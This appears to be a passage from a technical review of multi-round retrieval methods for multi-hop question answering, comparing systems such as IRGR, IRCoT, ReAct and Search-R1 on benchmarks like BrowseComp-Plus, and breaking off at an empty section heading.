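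Zhang and colleagues tested this on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5's 272,000-token window can hold. With the programming environment, GPT-5 answered 91.3 percent of the questions correctly at an average cost of $0.99 each. They estimated that having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read all of a question's documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. An agent that read the documents in order and summarised them whenever its window filled up scored 70.5 percent.

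The method saves money partly because the model doesn't read everything. On these questions, the model often used its prior knowledge to select which parts of the text to examine, so in practice it searched repeatedly within the 1,000 documents.

The test also left out the first stage of retrieval. The researchers included all the evidence in the 1,000 documents and chose the rest at random. A system starting from the full corpus would have to find the evidence itself. The best retriever in the BrowseComp-Plus tests put only 76.7 percent of the evidence in its top 1,000, among documents that resembled the question much more closely than random ones do.

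## How multi-round retrieval works

With its programming environment, GPT-5 could search the 1,000 documents again whenever it found new information. Multi-round retrieval applies the same idea to the full corpus. The system retrieves a few items, reasons over them and uses the result to write its next query. It ranks the whole corpus again for each query, so a premise ranked 50,000th for one query can be near the top for the next.

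### The loop

Mishra and colleagues describe the process in terms of a working memory *M*, which holds what the system has found and concluded so far. The loop runs as follows:

1. Put the question *q* in the memory.
2. Choose the next action from what the memory contains: retrieve, reason or stop.
3. To retrieve, write a query, send it to the retriever and add the returned items *o* to the memory, so that $M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{o_t\}$.
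4. To reason, write an intermediate conclusion *c* and add that instead, so that $M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{c_t\}$.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the action was to stop or the system has reached its limit on the number of actions.
6. Write the output from everything in the memory.

Single-round retrieval goes through step 3 once, with *q* as the query, and then straight to step 6.

Mishra and colleagues model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices made with incomplete information. The unobserved part is the corpus, except for what the system's queries have returned. Early systems used a fixed rule for the choice in step 2, such as retrieving after a set number of tokens. Mishra and colleagues call a system agentic only if the model makes that choice.

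On the river question, the loop might run like this:

| Round | Query | Sentence found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which river supplies the town that produced the Marrow Street clock? | Ilse Tarn built the Marrow Street clock. | The maker was Ilse Tarn. |
| 2 | Where did Ilse Tarn work? | Ilse Tarn never worked outside Velby. | The clock came from Velby. |
| 3 | Which river supplies Velby? | The river Skarn supplies Velby with drinking water. | The river is the Skarn. |

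### Why an intermediate conclusion reaches new evidence

The sentence about Tarn's workplace has no words in common with the original question, but it shares "Ilse" and "Tarn" with the second query. Both words are rare in the corpus, so the sentence now ranks near the top. The retriever and the corpus are unchanged, but the query is better because the first round supplied a name that the question lacks.

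A later query can also leave out words that are no longer needed. "Marrow" is one of the rarest words in the original question, so repeating it in a query raises the rank of sentences about Marrow Street, which don't help find a river. The third query drops the street and the clock and keeps only the town. The Skarn sentence had tied with the corresponding sentence for every other town, but with "Velby" in the query it ranks above them.

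*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Given the question "In which country was the roller coaster Lost Gravity manufactured?", a retriever finds the coaster's Wikipedia page, which doesn't give the country. A reader has to work out that the company Mack Rides built it, and then search for Mack Rides.

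Multi-round retrieval can require far less text than a single round. Three rounds with a cutoff of 10 return at most 30 sentences, or about 600 tokens, while reaching the 50,000th sentence in one round takes a million tokens. The cap on complete explanations still applies, but to the combined results of all rounds.

Some multi-step questions don't have this dependency. To find out which of two people was born first, a system can look up their birth years in either order or at the same time, because both names are already in the question.

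### IRGR: a new search for each step of the tree

*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* applied the loop to EntailmentBank in 2022. Its system, IRGR, combines a dense retriever with a generator based on T5-large, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the T5 behind EntailmentWriter. The generator writes one step of the tree at a time, and the retriever runs before each step:

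$$\mathcal{L}_t=\text{retriever}(h,\,s_{t-1})$$

$$s_t=\text{generator}(h,\,\mathcal{L}_t,\,S_{1:t-1})$$

Here *h* is the hypothesis, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the set of premises retrieved in round *t*, $s_t$ is the step written in that round, and $S_{1:t-1}$ is the list of all earlier steps. The retriever uses the hypothesis and the last step, while the generator also receives the steps before it. The loop ends when a step's conclusion is the hypothesis.

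IRGR builds the query by joining the hypothesis to the last step and encoding the combined text as a single embedding. The researchers trained the encoder on pairs of queries and premises. The target score was 1 for a premise used in the step that the query contained, 0.75 for a premise from elsewhere in the same gold tree, and 0 for an unrelated sentence. Some of the unrelated sentences were harder to reject because the untrained encoder had ranked them highly. Each round returns fewer than 25 premises so that they fit into T5's 512 tokens.

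The first round is the hardest because there is no earlier step to add to the query. The tree also grows from the leaves towards the root, so the generator may first need the premises that least resemble the hypothesis. To address this, the researchers used conditional retrieval, which selects premises one at a time. The retriever chooses the first 15 by their similarity to the hypothesis alone, then adds premises it has already selected to the query for the rest. This assumes that premises deep in a tree resemble each other more than they resemble the hypothesis. In the astronaut example, a sentence about animals and oxygen could lead the retriever to "a human is a kind of animal".

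The researchers count conditional retrieval as a single retrieval because the generator writes nothing until retrieval ends. But each selection changes the next query, so it is a simple form of multi-round retrieval without the reasoning.

After each step, IRGR removes the premises that the step used and adds the step itself to the generator's input. The conclusion stands in for the premises behind it, which frees space for new ones. An example from the paper's appendix has the hypothesis that notebook paper can be recycled many times, and three premises:

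- sent1 defines a recyclable material as one that people can recycle or reuse many times.
- sent2 states that paper is recyclable.
- sent3 states that notebook paper is a kind of paper.

| Round | Premises in the input | Earlier steps in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sent1, sent2, sent3 | none | `sent2 & sent3 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable` |
| 2 | sent1 | the step that produced int1 | `int1 & sent1 -> hypothesis` |

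In the first round, the generator applies a fact about paper in general to notebook paper, which gives the conclusion int1. In the second round, sent2 and sent3 are no longer in the input. The generator needs only int1 and the definition in sent1 to reach the hypothesis, and the loop then stops.

This example shows how the generator was trained, so it contains only gold premises and no retrieval. In use, each round would also retrieve a new set of sentences, most of them irrelevant. All three premises here share words with the hypothesis, so a decent retriever could find them in one round.

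### What the extra rounds added

The researchers kept the same generator and varied the retrieval in the full-corpus task:

| Retrieval | Leaf F1 | Trees with all leaves correct | Step F1 | Fully correct trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, from the hypothesis alone | 36.1 | 3.8% | 6.1 | 3.2% |
| Once, with conditional retrieval | 46.6 | 10.0% | 11.3 | 8.2% |
| Conditional retrieval, then a new search for each step | 45.6 | 11.8% | 16.1 | 11.5% |

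The last column corresponds to 11, 28 and 39 trees out of 340. Conditional retrieval therefore adds 17 trees, and searching again between steps adds another 11. The second gain is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

It is also unclear whether the later rounds helped by finding missing evidence. If they had, leaf F1 should have risen, but it fell by a point. Step F1 rose from 11.3 to 16.1, so the main improvement was in how the generator combined its premises. Without the later rounds, 34 trees had all the right leaves, and 28 of those were fully correct. With them, 40 had all the right leaves, and 39 of those were fully correct. Roughly half of the gain in fully correct trees thus seems to have come from more trees having the right leaves, and the other half from fewer mistakes in combining those leaves. A search aimed at the current step may give the generator fewer plausible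 but irrelevant sentences to choose from, although the researchers didn't test this.

Writing the tree one step at a time doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. When the researchers supplied every premise, mixed with distractors, IRGR got 21.8 percent of trees right, and a same-sized EntailmentWriter, which wrote the whole tree at once, got 20.9 percent. IRGR's leaf F1 was much lower, 69.9 against 84.3.

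In the full-corpus task, IRGR got no tree with three or more steps fully right. About half of the test questions have trees of that size, and repeated searching should matter most for them. All 39 correct trees had one or two steps, so none depended on more than one round of retrieval after the first.

To test what the loop could achieve with perfect reasoning, the researchers replaced the generator's intermediate conclusions in the queries with the annotators'. Full-set recall rose to 51.5 percent (175 questions), compared with 44.7 percent (152 questions) for conditional retrieval alone. Even then, nearly half of the questions lacked at least one premise. Some of the gain may come from retrieving more text, since the repeated searches could return more than 25 premises in total.

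The generator's conclusions were much worse than the annotators'. In a sample of imperfect trees, 56 percent of the step errors were conclusions that didn't follow from their premises, and another 17 percent were copies of a premise. An invalid conclusion can misdirect the next search, and a copied one adds nothing new to the query.

### Four choices in later designs

Researchers have since built many versions of the loop. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, compare them by four design choices. They collected 252 papers and classified the 104 systems that the papers described in enough detail:

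| Choice | Options, with number of systems |
|---|---|
| When to retrieve | before reasoning starts (56); between reasoning steps (39); according to a plan written first (18); along several competing lines of reasoning (13) |
| What chooses the next action | fixed rules (56); a learned policy (53); a search through possible actions (9) |
| How to organise the corpus | a graph of linked items (47); a flat list (33); a tree of summaries (3); very long passages (3); live web search and other arrangements (20) |
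| When to stop | a fixed budget (97); a simple sign that the work is finished (47); a separate check (15); the model's confidence (2) |

The numbers for each choice add up to more than 104 because a system can combine options. They describe research papers, so they may not reflect what companies have deployed. Ji and colleagues also warn against attributing score differences between papers to one design choice, since the systems use different models, retrievers and budgets.

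IRGR retrieves between reasoning steps from a flat list, follows a fixed rule, and stops when it reaches the hypothesis. Most later systems changed one or two of these choices.

### When to retrieve

Khot and colleagues' method, IRCoT, replaces IRGR's formal steps with ordinary written reasoning. It uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. IRCoT first uses the question to retrieve a few paragraphs. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query, and IRCoT adds the new paragraphs to those already collected. This repeats until a sentence contains the phrase "answer is:" or the model has written eight sentences. A separate call to the model then answers the question from the collected paragraphs, which worked better than taking the answer from the reasoning written during the loop.

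IRCoT needs no training, only some worked examples in the prompt. It searches with the latest sentence alone, so it can move further from the question than IRGR, which may or may not help. IRGR repeats the hypothesis in every query, which keeps the search on the subject but also favours sentences that resemble the hypothesis.

Khot and colleagues tested the method more carefully than IRGR's researchers had, because they gave IRCoT and single-round retrieval the same limit of 15 paragraphs. Both methods used BM25. With GPT-3 writing the reasoning, IRCoT raised evidence recall by 11.3 percentage points on HotpotQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue, 21.2 on IIRC and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another collection of multi-step questions. Since IRCoT could retrieve no more text than single-round retrieval, the improvement must come from better queries.

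The gains were smaller when Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, generated the reasoning. On MuSiQue, recall rose by only 3.5 points. The retriever was the same, which suggests that the quality of the reasoning limits what later rounds can retrieve. Better recall didn't always lead to better answers. GPT-3's score on IIRC didn't improve, probably because it had already learned many of the facts in training.

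Self-Ask, another method from 2022, uses explicit questions as queries. The model splits the original question into follow-up questions, sends each one to a search engine and uses the answer to write the next. For the river question, the follow-ups would be "Who built the Marrow Street clock?" and then the second and third queries in the first table. Searching with a follow-up question instead of a sentence of reasoning makes the query describe the missing information rather than the model's latest conclusion. The question format may suit dense retrievers, whose training queries are often questions.

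A follow-up question has to make sense on its own. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CompactRAG*, give the example of a question about where the discoverer of penicillin was born. A model may split it into "Who discovered penicillin?" and "Where was he born?", but the second question doesn't identify "he" for the retriever. Their system uses a small model to rewrite the second question with the name in it. When they removed this model and attached the name to the unchanged question, accuracy fell by 4.4 to 7.2 points on three datasets. The query still contained the right name, so its wording evidently matters too.

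Other systems write a full plan before they search. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, argue that models often fix on a name too early. A model asked who wrote the book behind the film *Lincoln* may search for Abraham Lincoln and return the author of some biography of him. STRIDE first writes a plan without names, which here is to find the film's source book and then the book's author. It then turns the plan into specific questions.

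A second component, the supervisor, keeps a list of the questions that STRIDE has answered, those still open and the queries that have failed. It finds every open question whose prerequisites are complete and chooses one of three actions for each:

- retrieve, if the question needs a fact and no search has failed yet
- rewrite, if an earlier query found nothing useful
- answer, if the facts already collected are enough

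The supervisor can run independent questions in parallel, such as looking up two people's birth years, and hold back any question that needs an earlier answer. Chen and colleagues tested each component's contribution with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MuSiQue, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 28.8 to 18.3 percent when a fixed sequence replaced the supervisor, but only to 27.2 percent without the abstract plan. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing either the supervisor or the plan lowered the share by about 20 points or more. An abstract plan therefore helps much more on some kinds of question than on others, while the ability to react to a failed search helped on both datasets.

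### What chooses the next action

IRCoT always alternates between reasoning and retrieval. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the model more control by treating search as a tool it can call. Each turn has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is free text that stays in the context window but has no effect outside it. The action is a command to the tool, and the observation is what the tool returns.

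For questions answered from Wikipedia, the model had three actions:

- search for a page by name, which returned the page's first five sentences or, if there was no such page, five similar names
- look up a string in the current page, which returned the next sentence containing it
- finish with an answer

Yao and colleagues made this tool weaker than a standard retriever so that the model would have to reason about what to search for. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, learned the format from six worked examples in the prompt. The model could plan in its thoughts, note that a page lacked the fact it needed, or try another name. Although the model chooses the action and the query within each turn, Ji and colleagues classify ReAct as rule-based because the prompt sets the pattern of turns.

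Access to search didn't automatically make answers more accurate. On HotpotQA, ReAct got 27.4 percent exactly right, compared with 25.7 percent for a version that acted without writing thoughts and 29.4 percent for chain-of-thought reasoning from memory. But ReAct's answers were better supported than chain-of-thought's. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs for each method and found invented facts or reasoning in 6 percent of ReAct's correct runs and 14 percent of chain-of-thought's. These inventions also caused 56 percent of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed mainly through faulty reasoning, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, and through searches that returned nothing useful.

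The best result, 35.1 percent, came from combining the methods. The system used ReAct first. If that produced no answer within seven steps, the system took the most common answer from 21 attempts to reason from memory, so those answers weren't grounded in retrieved text.

Prompts can show a model how to search, but they don't correct it when it searches badly. *Search-R1* (2025) trains the model to search by reinforcement learning. The model reasons in text and writes each search query between two special markers. The software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues reasoning, searching again as needed. With the same retriever, training data and starting models, the average relative improvement over systems with ordinary retrieval was 41 percent for one model and 20 percent for another. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar agent that learns only from the final outcome,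 without examples of good reasoning steps.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment*, explain one common training method, group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt *i* receives a reward $r_i$. The method then compares that reward with those of the other attempts:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

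Suppose the model tries the river question four times and names the Skarn only on the first attempt. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the first attempt, including its search queries, more likely and those in the others less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

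Rewarding the final answer doesn't directly reward complete evidence. If the first attempt guessed that Tarn worked in Velby and another attempt looked it up, both would receive a reward of 1, and the guess would take one fewer search. On questions that are hard to guess, looking things up should lead to the reward more often, which is presumably how such agents learn to search at all.

Even after training, *Search-R1* reasons before retrieving anything from the corpus, so its first plan may rest on a wrong assumption about what the corpus contains. Wang and colleagues added one retrieval before this reasoning, using the original question as the query, as IRGR and IRCoT had done. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and small corpora, this raised *Search-R1*'s average share of exactly correct answers across six datasets from 38.3 to 47.9 percent. The share fell by four percentage points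 on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one lookup.

### How to organise the corpus

All the systems described so far can work with a flat list of passages. A graph instead stores links between people, places and documents. If it linked Ilse Tarn to Velby and Velby to the Skarn, a system could follow the chain without writing a new query to match the next sentence. Ji and colleagues report that graphs tend to produce more coherent chains of evidence, but someone has to build the graph and keep it up to date.

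Yang and colleagues changed the corpus in another way. Before any user asks a question, a language model rewrites every document as short question-and-answer pairs, each containing one fact. At query time, the main model splits the user's question into parts. Two much smaller models then find the answer to each part and insert it into the next, and the main model writes the final answer. The main model runs twice, however many hops the question has. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 1,900 tokens per question, compared with 6,900 for Self-Ask and 10,200 for IRCoT, not counting the tokens used to rewrite the corpus.

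Rewriting the corpus is another step where a premise can be lost, because no later query can retrieve a fact that the rewritten corpus leaves out. The quality of the rewriting mattered in the tests. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 points when GPT-4 rewrote the corpus instead of Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama answering the questions in both cases.

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the index. In their method, direct corpus interaction, an agent searches the original files with command-line tools. The most important is `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given pattern. The agent can chain commands to find lines that contain two clues, or open a file and read only the text around a match.

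A search for "Tarn" would return the sentence about where she worked even if it barely resembled the original question, because the search has no similarity ranking that could push the sentence below a cutoff. The sentence could still be left out, because agents often ask for only the first few matches and the harness may shorten long results. The agent also has to guess the right words. If the sentence said "the clockmaker" instead of "Ilse Tarn", a search for her name would miss it.

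Li and colleagues compared this method with a dense retriever on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano for both. The agent with direct access found an average of 28.0 percent of the gold documents for each question, about half as many as the 56.7 percent found with the dense retriever. Yet it answered 73 questions correctly, compared with 45. The researchers attribute this to what the agent did inside the documents it found, which they measured with a localisation score. If a document has *b* segments of equal length and the agent sees an excerpt of *a* segments, then

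$$\text{localisation}=1-\frac{\log a}{\log b}.$$

In a document of 100 segments, an excerpt of one segment scores 1, an excerpt of ten scores 0.5, and the whole document scores 0. The average score was 0.484 with direct access, equivalent to an excerpt of about 11 segments in a document of that length, and 0.217 with the dense retriever, equivalent to about 37 segments.

Short excerpts leave room in the context window for more searches, and the agent can check an exact detail before relying on it. But finding half as many gold documents may be a serious loss when the task calls for a complete explanation.

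The method also needs more tool calls and becomes less accurate as the corpus grows. Li and colleagues doubled the corpus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant web pages, this time using the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average number of tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was down to 37.5 percent, and 20 runs ended because they reached the limit on tool calls. A search pattern that matches a few lines in a small corpus can match thousands in a large one, and without a ranking the agent has to narrow them down itself.

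### When to stop

Nearly all the systems that Ji and colleagues classified have a fixed budget, usually a maximum number of steps or tokens. IRCoT stops after eight sentences, ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA, and STRIDE after five rounds in its tests. Li and colleagues allowed their agents 300 turns. Most systems can also stop earlier, for example when the model gives an answer or completes its plan.

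Allowing more steps helps only if the model can use them. Yao and colleagues found that allowing ReAct more than seven steps didn't improve its results on HotpotQA. Fewer than 1 percent of its correct runs had needed all seven.

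## How much missing evidence later rounds recover

A system that searches twenty times reads more text than one that retrieves once, and its model usually reasons for longer too. If its answers are better, the later queries may have found evidence that the first one missed, but the extra text or reasoning could also be responsible. The cause matters to designers because they can add text or reasoning without repeated searches, by retrieving more passages at once or giving the model a larger reasoning budget.

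### One query or many, with the same number of results

The BrowseComp-Plus tests allow a rough comparison between repeated searches and a single query. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a search tool that returned five results per query. With the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 averaged 21.7 searches per question, or about 109 results, and found 79.0 percent of the evidence documents. A single query returning 100 results found 47.7 percent, and one returning 1,000 found slightly less than GPT-5 did. The average question had 6.1 evidence documents, of which GPT-5 found about 4.8 and the 100-result query about 2.9. GPT-5 therefore recovered roughly three fifths of what that query missed.

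Most other agents gained less. The fifth column below estimates the recall of a single query returning the same number of results. The estimates interpolate between the published cutoffs of 5, 100 and 1,000, assuming recall rises by about the same amount each time the cutoff increases tenfold.

| Agent | Searches | Results | Evidence recall | One query, same number of results (estimate) | Correct answers |
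|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 109 | 79.0% | 49% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 24.0 | 120 | 73.2% | 50% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.2 | 51 | 50.8% | 40% | 36.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 23.9 | 119 | 49.3% | 50% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 43 | 36.9% | 38% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 5 | 7.8% | 14% | 10.4% |

By this estimate, neither GPT-4.1 nor gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gained anything from repeated searches. gpt-oss-20B searched as often as o3 and received the same number of results from the same retriever, so the 24-point difference in their recall must come from their queries. Qwen3-32B usually searched only once, and its query worked less well than the full question would have.

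The estimates probably understate the agents' performance a little, because queries on the same subject return some of the same documents, and the result count includes these repeats.

Repeated searching helped much more with BM25. The top 100 results of a single BM25 query contained 4.7 percent of the evidence, whereas GPT-5, searching repeatedly, found 61.7 percent in about 116 results. Even GPT-4.1 found 16.4 percent in about 52. BrowseComp-Plus questions leave out the names that would identify the right documents, but an agent that has found or guessed a name can put it in the next query.

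*LiveBrowseComp* traced the queries of several search agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that, for every model, more than half contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. In later rounds the share passed 60 percent. Some of those queries were probably sound inferences from earlier results, but others must have started from memory, which would not help with a private corpus. In the same study, scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower on questions about obscure recent facts than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both. GPT-5's gain of 30 points would therefore probably be smaller on material the model has never seen.

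Many explanations remain incomplete even when evidence recall is high. If GPT-5's misses were independent, it would have found all the evidence for about 24 percent of questions (0.79^6.1). The true share is probably higher because misses tend to cluster in some questions, but GPT-5 certainly answered many questions correctly without finding all the evidence. It retrieved 79.0 percent of all evidence documents, but its answers cited only 62.3 percent, with an average of 4.3 documents cited per answer.

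### More reasoning and more searching

The gpt-oss models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Chen and colleagues ran the 20-billion-parameter version at each level with the same retriever:

| Reasoning effort | Searches | Evidence recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| High | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% |

Recall, accuracy and the number of searches all rise with effort, so the test can't separate the effect of thinking longer from that of reading more. The gains in recall shrink at higher effort. Going from low to medium effort added 12 searches and 24 points of recall, while medium to high added 10 searches and 8 points.

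Comparing model sizes is more informative about reasoning. At high effort, the 120-billion-parameter version found 52.6 percent of the evidence, only about three percentage points more than the smaller one, but answered 42.9 percent of questions correctly, about eight points more. The larger model apparently made better use of similar evidence, or remembered more.

In the oracle test, Chen and colleagues gave models all the evidence documents, so no search was needed. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3 percent, compared with 35.4 and 10.4 percent when they had to search. Annotators checked the questions GPT-4.1 still got wrong with the documents and confirmed that the documents supported the right answers. Providing the documents narrowed the gap between the two models from 25 points to about 10.

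GPT-4.1 doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the lack of one can't have held it back on most of these questions. Some of the 58-point gap has other causes, since in the oracle test the model read whole documents with no irrelevant ones among them. But letting it open whole documents during its search had closed only about eight points of the gap.

### Tests that limit searches or text

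The cleanest comparison of multi-round and single-round retrieval is still from 2022. Both methods had the same limit of 15 paragraphs, and IRCoT, the multi-round method, found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the evidence. Later studies have mostly limited the number of searches or tokens, which is a weaker control.

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, gave six models a limit of 16,000 tokens per question and varied how many searches they could make. Each search returned five passages. Averaging their results across the six models gives the following accuracies:

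| Dataset | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56% | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| TriviaQA | 59% | 68% | 72% | 77% |

The token limit set only a maximum, so a model with three searches could still read three times as many passages as a model with one. The study doesn't include a run with one search and 15 passages, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional text.

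Much of the benefit of a second search seems to be that it gives the model another try after a poor first query. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 13 points between one search and three, against 19 on HotpotQA, even though TriviaQA questions often need only a single document, so most of them have no chain of documents for a second query to follow. The differences between models fit this reading. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini scored about 86 percent with one search and gained nothing from more, while Gemma 3 27B rose from 33 percent with one search to 70 with three.

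*ARK* (2026), a benchmark for retrieving text and images, includes a case in which nearly all the gain from later rounds came from having more tries. One agent ranked the right item first for 12.8 percent of questions in its first round and 14.1 percent in its fifth, so its later queries were hardly better than its first. But different rounds succeeded on different questions, and over five rounds the agent ranked the right item first at least once for 26.5 percent of questions. Taking the top five results of the first query might have found the right item as often.

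Other experiments suggest that retrieving more text is not enough to improve answers. In *Tessera* (2026), a small model could search up to eight times per question. Adding a fourth passage to every search result made its input about a third longer but left accuracy almost unchanged (−0.05 points). *Fishing for Answers* (2025) combined a large first retrieval with an iterative system to get the advantages of both, but every combined version did worse than the iterative system alone. With a long first result in its window, the model often failed to make the follow-up searches it needed. A component meant to delete useless passages also began to delete useful ones.

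The gain also depends on the kind of question. *DynaKRAG* (2026) compares a system that decides what to retrieve next with a fixed-K baseline on 2WikiMultiHopQA. F1 rose by 24.3 points on compositional questions, where the second lookup depends on the first, and by 8.0 on comparison questions, where the lookups are independent. The system also learned to retrieve less often for comparisons, 1.7 times on average instead of about 2.9. These results would fit the explanation that later rounds help by building on intermediate conclusions. However, inference questions, such as who someone's grandfather was, gained only 7.7 points, even though they also need a chain of lookups.

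How many rounds of retrieval remain useful depends on how many hops the questions have. In *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025), which tested retrieval from graphs, IRCoT got most of its improvement from the second round and little from later ones. In *PAR²-RAG* (2026), quality rose as the number of steps increased from three to five or seven, but did not improve further or declined at ten. Both studies use questions with a few hops. A BrowseComp-Plus question can have half a dozen clues, and agents there were still finding evidence after twenty searches.

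Comparing long runs with short ones inside a single experiment can't show how much missing evidence later rounds recover, because difficult questions cause long runs. *Search-P1* (2026) found that failed attempts were more likely than successful ones to have used three or more searches.

Retrieving in a loop can improve results, but it also uses more computation. *AgenticRAG* (2026) used 52,300 tokens per question on one benchmark, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and ranked the right document first in 49.6 percent of cases, compared with 8.4 percent for the single search. On questions about financial filings, it used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search and answered 92 percent correctly, two percentage points below its score when given the right evidence. But *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that agentic retrieval cost up to 3.6 times as much as a fixed pipeline with components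 such as a reranker, and that a well-tuned pipeline could match or beat it.

### When iterative retrieval beat the gold evidence

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eleven models tested did better with iterative retrieval than when they received all the evidence at the start. This suggests that later rounds help in other ways besides finding missing evidence.

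They used 1,186 chemistry questions built from research papers, the chemical database PubChem and Wikipedia. Each question has a short answer and needs one to four hops, and the dataset records the passage behind each hop. Every model answered in three conditions:

- With no context, it answered from memory.
- With gold context, it received all the passages from which the question had been built, and nothing else.
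- With iterative retrieval, it searched the corpus for up to five rounds.

Each search returned ten passages of up to 220 words. The first query was the question itself. After each round, the model either answered or wrote a partial answer and a new query. To keep the context window small, the software gave the model the ten newest passages in full and at most two from each earlier round, up to 18 in total. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and accepted synonyms and chemical formulas.

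| Model | No context | Gold context | Iterative | Output tokens, gold | Output tokens, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 552 | 3,525 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 39.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% | 715 | 4,309 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% | 30 | 715 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 1,184 | 7,215 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 573 | 3,671 |
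| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% | 10 | 449 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 713 | 5,593 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 752 | 4,304 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 780 | 5,293 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 14 | 513 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% | 11 | 429 |
| Average | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% | | |

The last two columns suggest an explanation. When given the gold evidence, GPT-4o answered immediately, in 10 tokens on average. In the loop it wrote an average of 449, because it had to reason in steps, stating what it had established before each new search.

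Astaraki and colleagues tested this with a control. They gave three of the models the gold evidence again, with an instruction to reason step by step before answering:

| Model | Gold context | Gold context with step-by-step reasoning | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

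The instruction closed 85 percent of the gap for GPT-4o and about 80 percent for the two versions of Claude. Most of the loop's apparent advantage over ideal evidence therefore came from reasoning in steps, which needs no further retrieval. This control result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that staged retrieval often matters more than ideal evidence.

Output length doesn't explain the remaining three or four points, because the standard version of Claude wrote more when it reasoned over the gold evidence than in the loop (910 tokens against 715) and still scored lower. Astaraki and colleagues attribute these points to the way a loop fits each search to the current state of the reasoning. The gold passages may also not have been the best possible evidence.

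The gold passages average only 188 tokens each, so a four-hop question came with about 750 tokens of text. They contain the path to the answer because the question was built from them, but a passage can state a fact in a form that is hard to recognise. A model that searches may find the same fact stated more plainly elsewhere, or a page explaining that two names refer to one compound. With gold context, all eleven models failed on 73 questions, eight of which needed only one hop. With iterative retrieval, every one-hop question was answered by at least one model. One-hop questions don't require linking several facts, so in those eight cases the supplied passage was probably unclear or incomplete. Gold evidence is better treated as a strong baseline than as the upper limit of what a retriever could achieve.

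Models also got some questions wrong with iterative retrieval that they had otherwise answered correctly, which the averages don't show. Mistral Large answered 13.8 percent of the questions correctly only in the iterative condition, but its overall score was just 2.7 points higher than with gold context, so it missed about 11 percent that it had answered correctly with the gold passages. After searching, models also missed an average of 6.7 percent of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1 percent for Mistral Large.

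These results come from one subject and one controller, with models that newer ones have replaced. Few other studies include both a gold condition and a reasoning control, and many change several things at once. For example, *Hybrid-IR* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 10 points on medical questions, but its system adds a graph retriever as well as extra rounds.

### Long answers and complete lists

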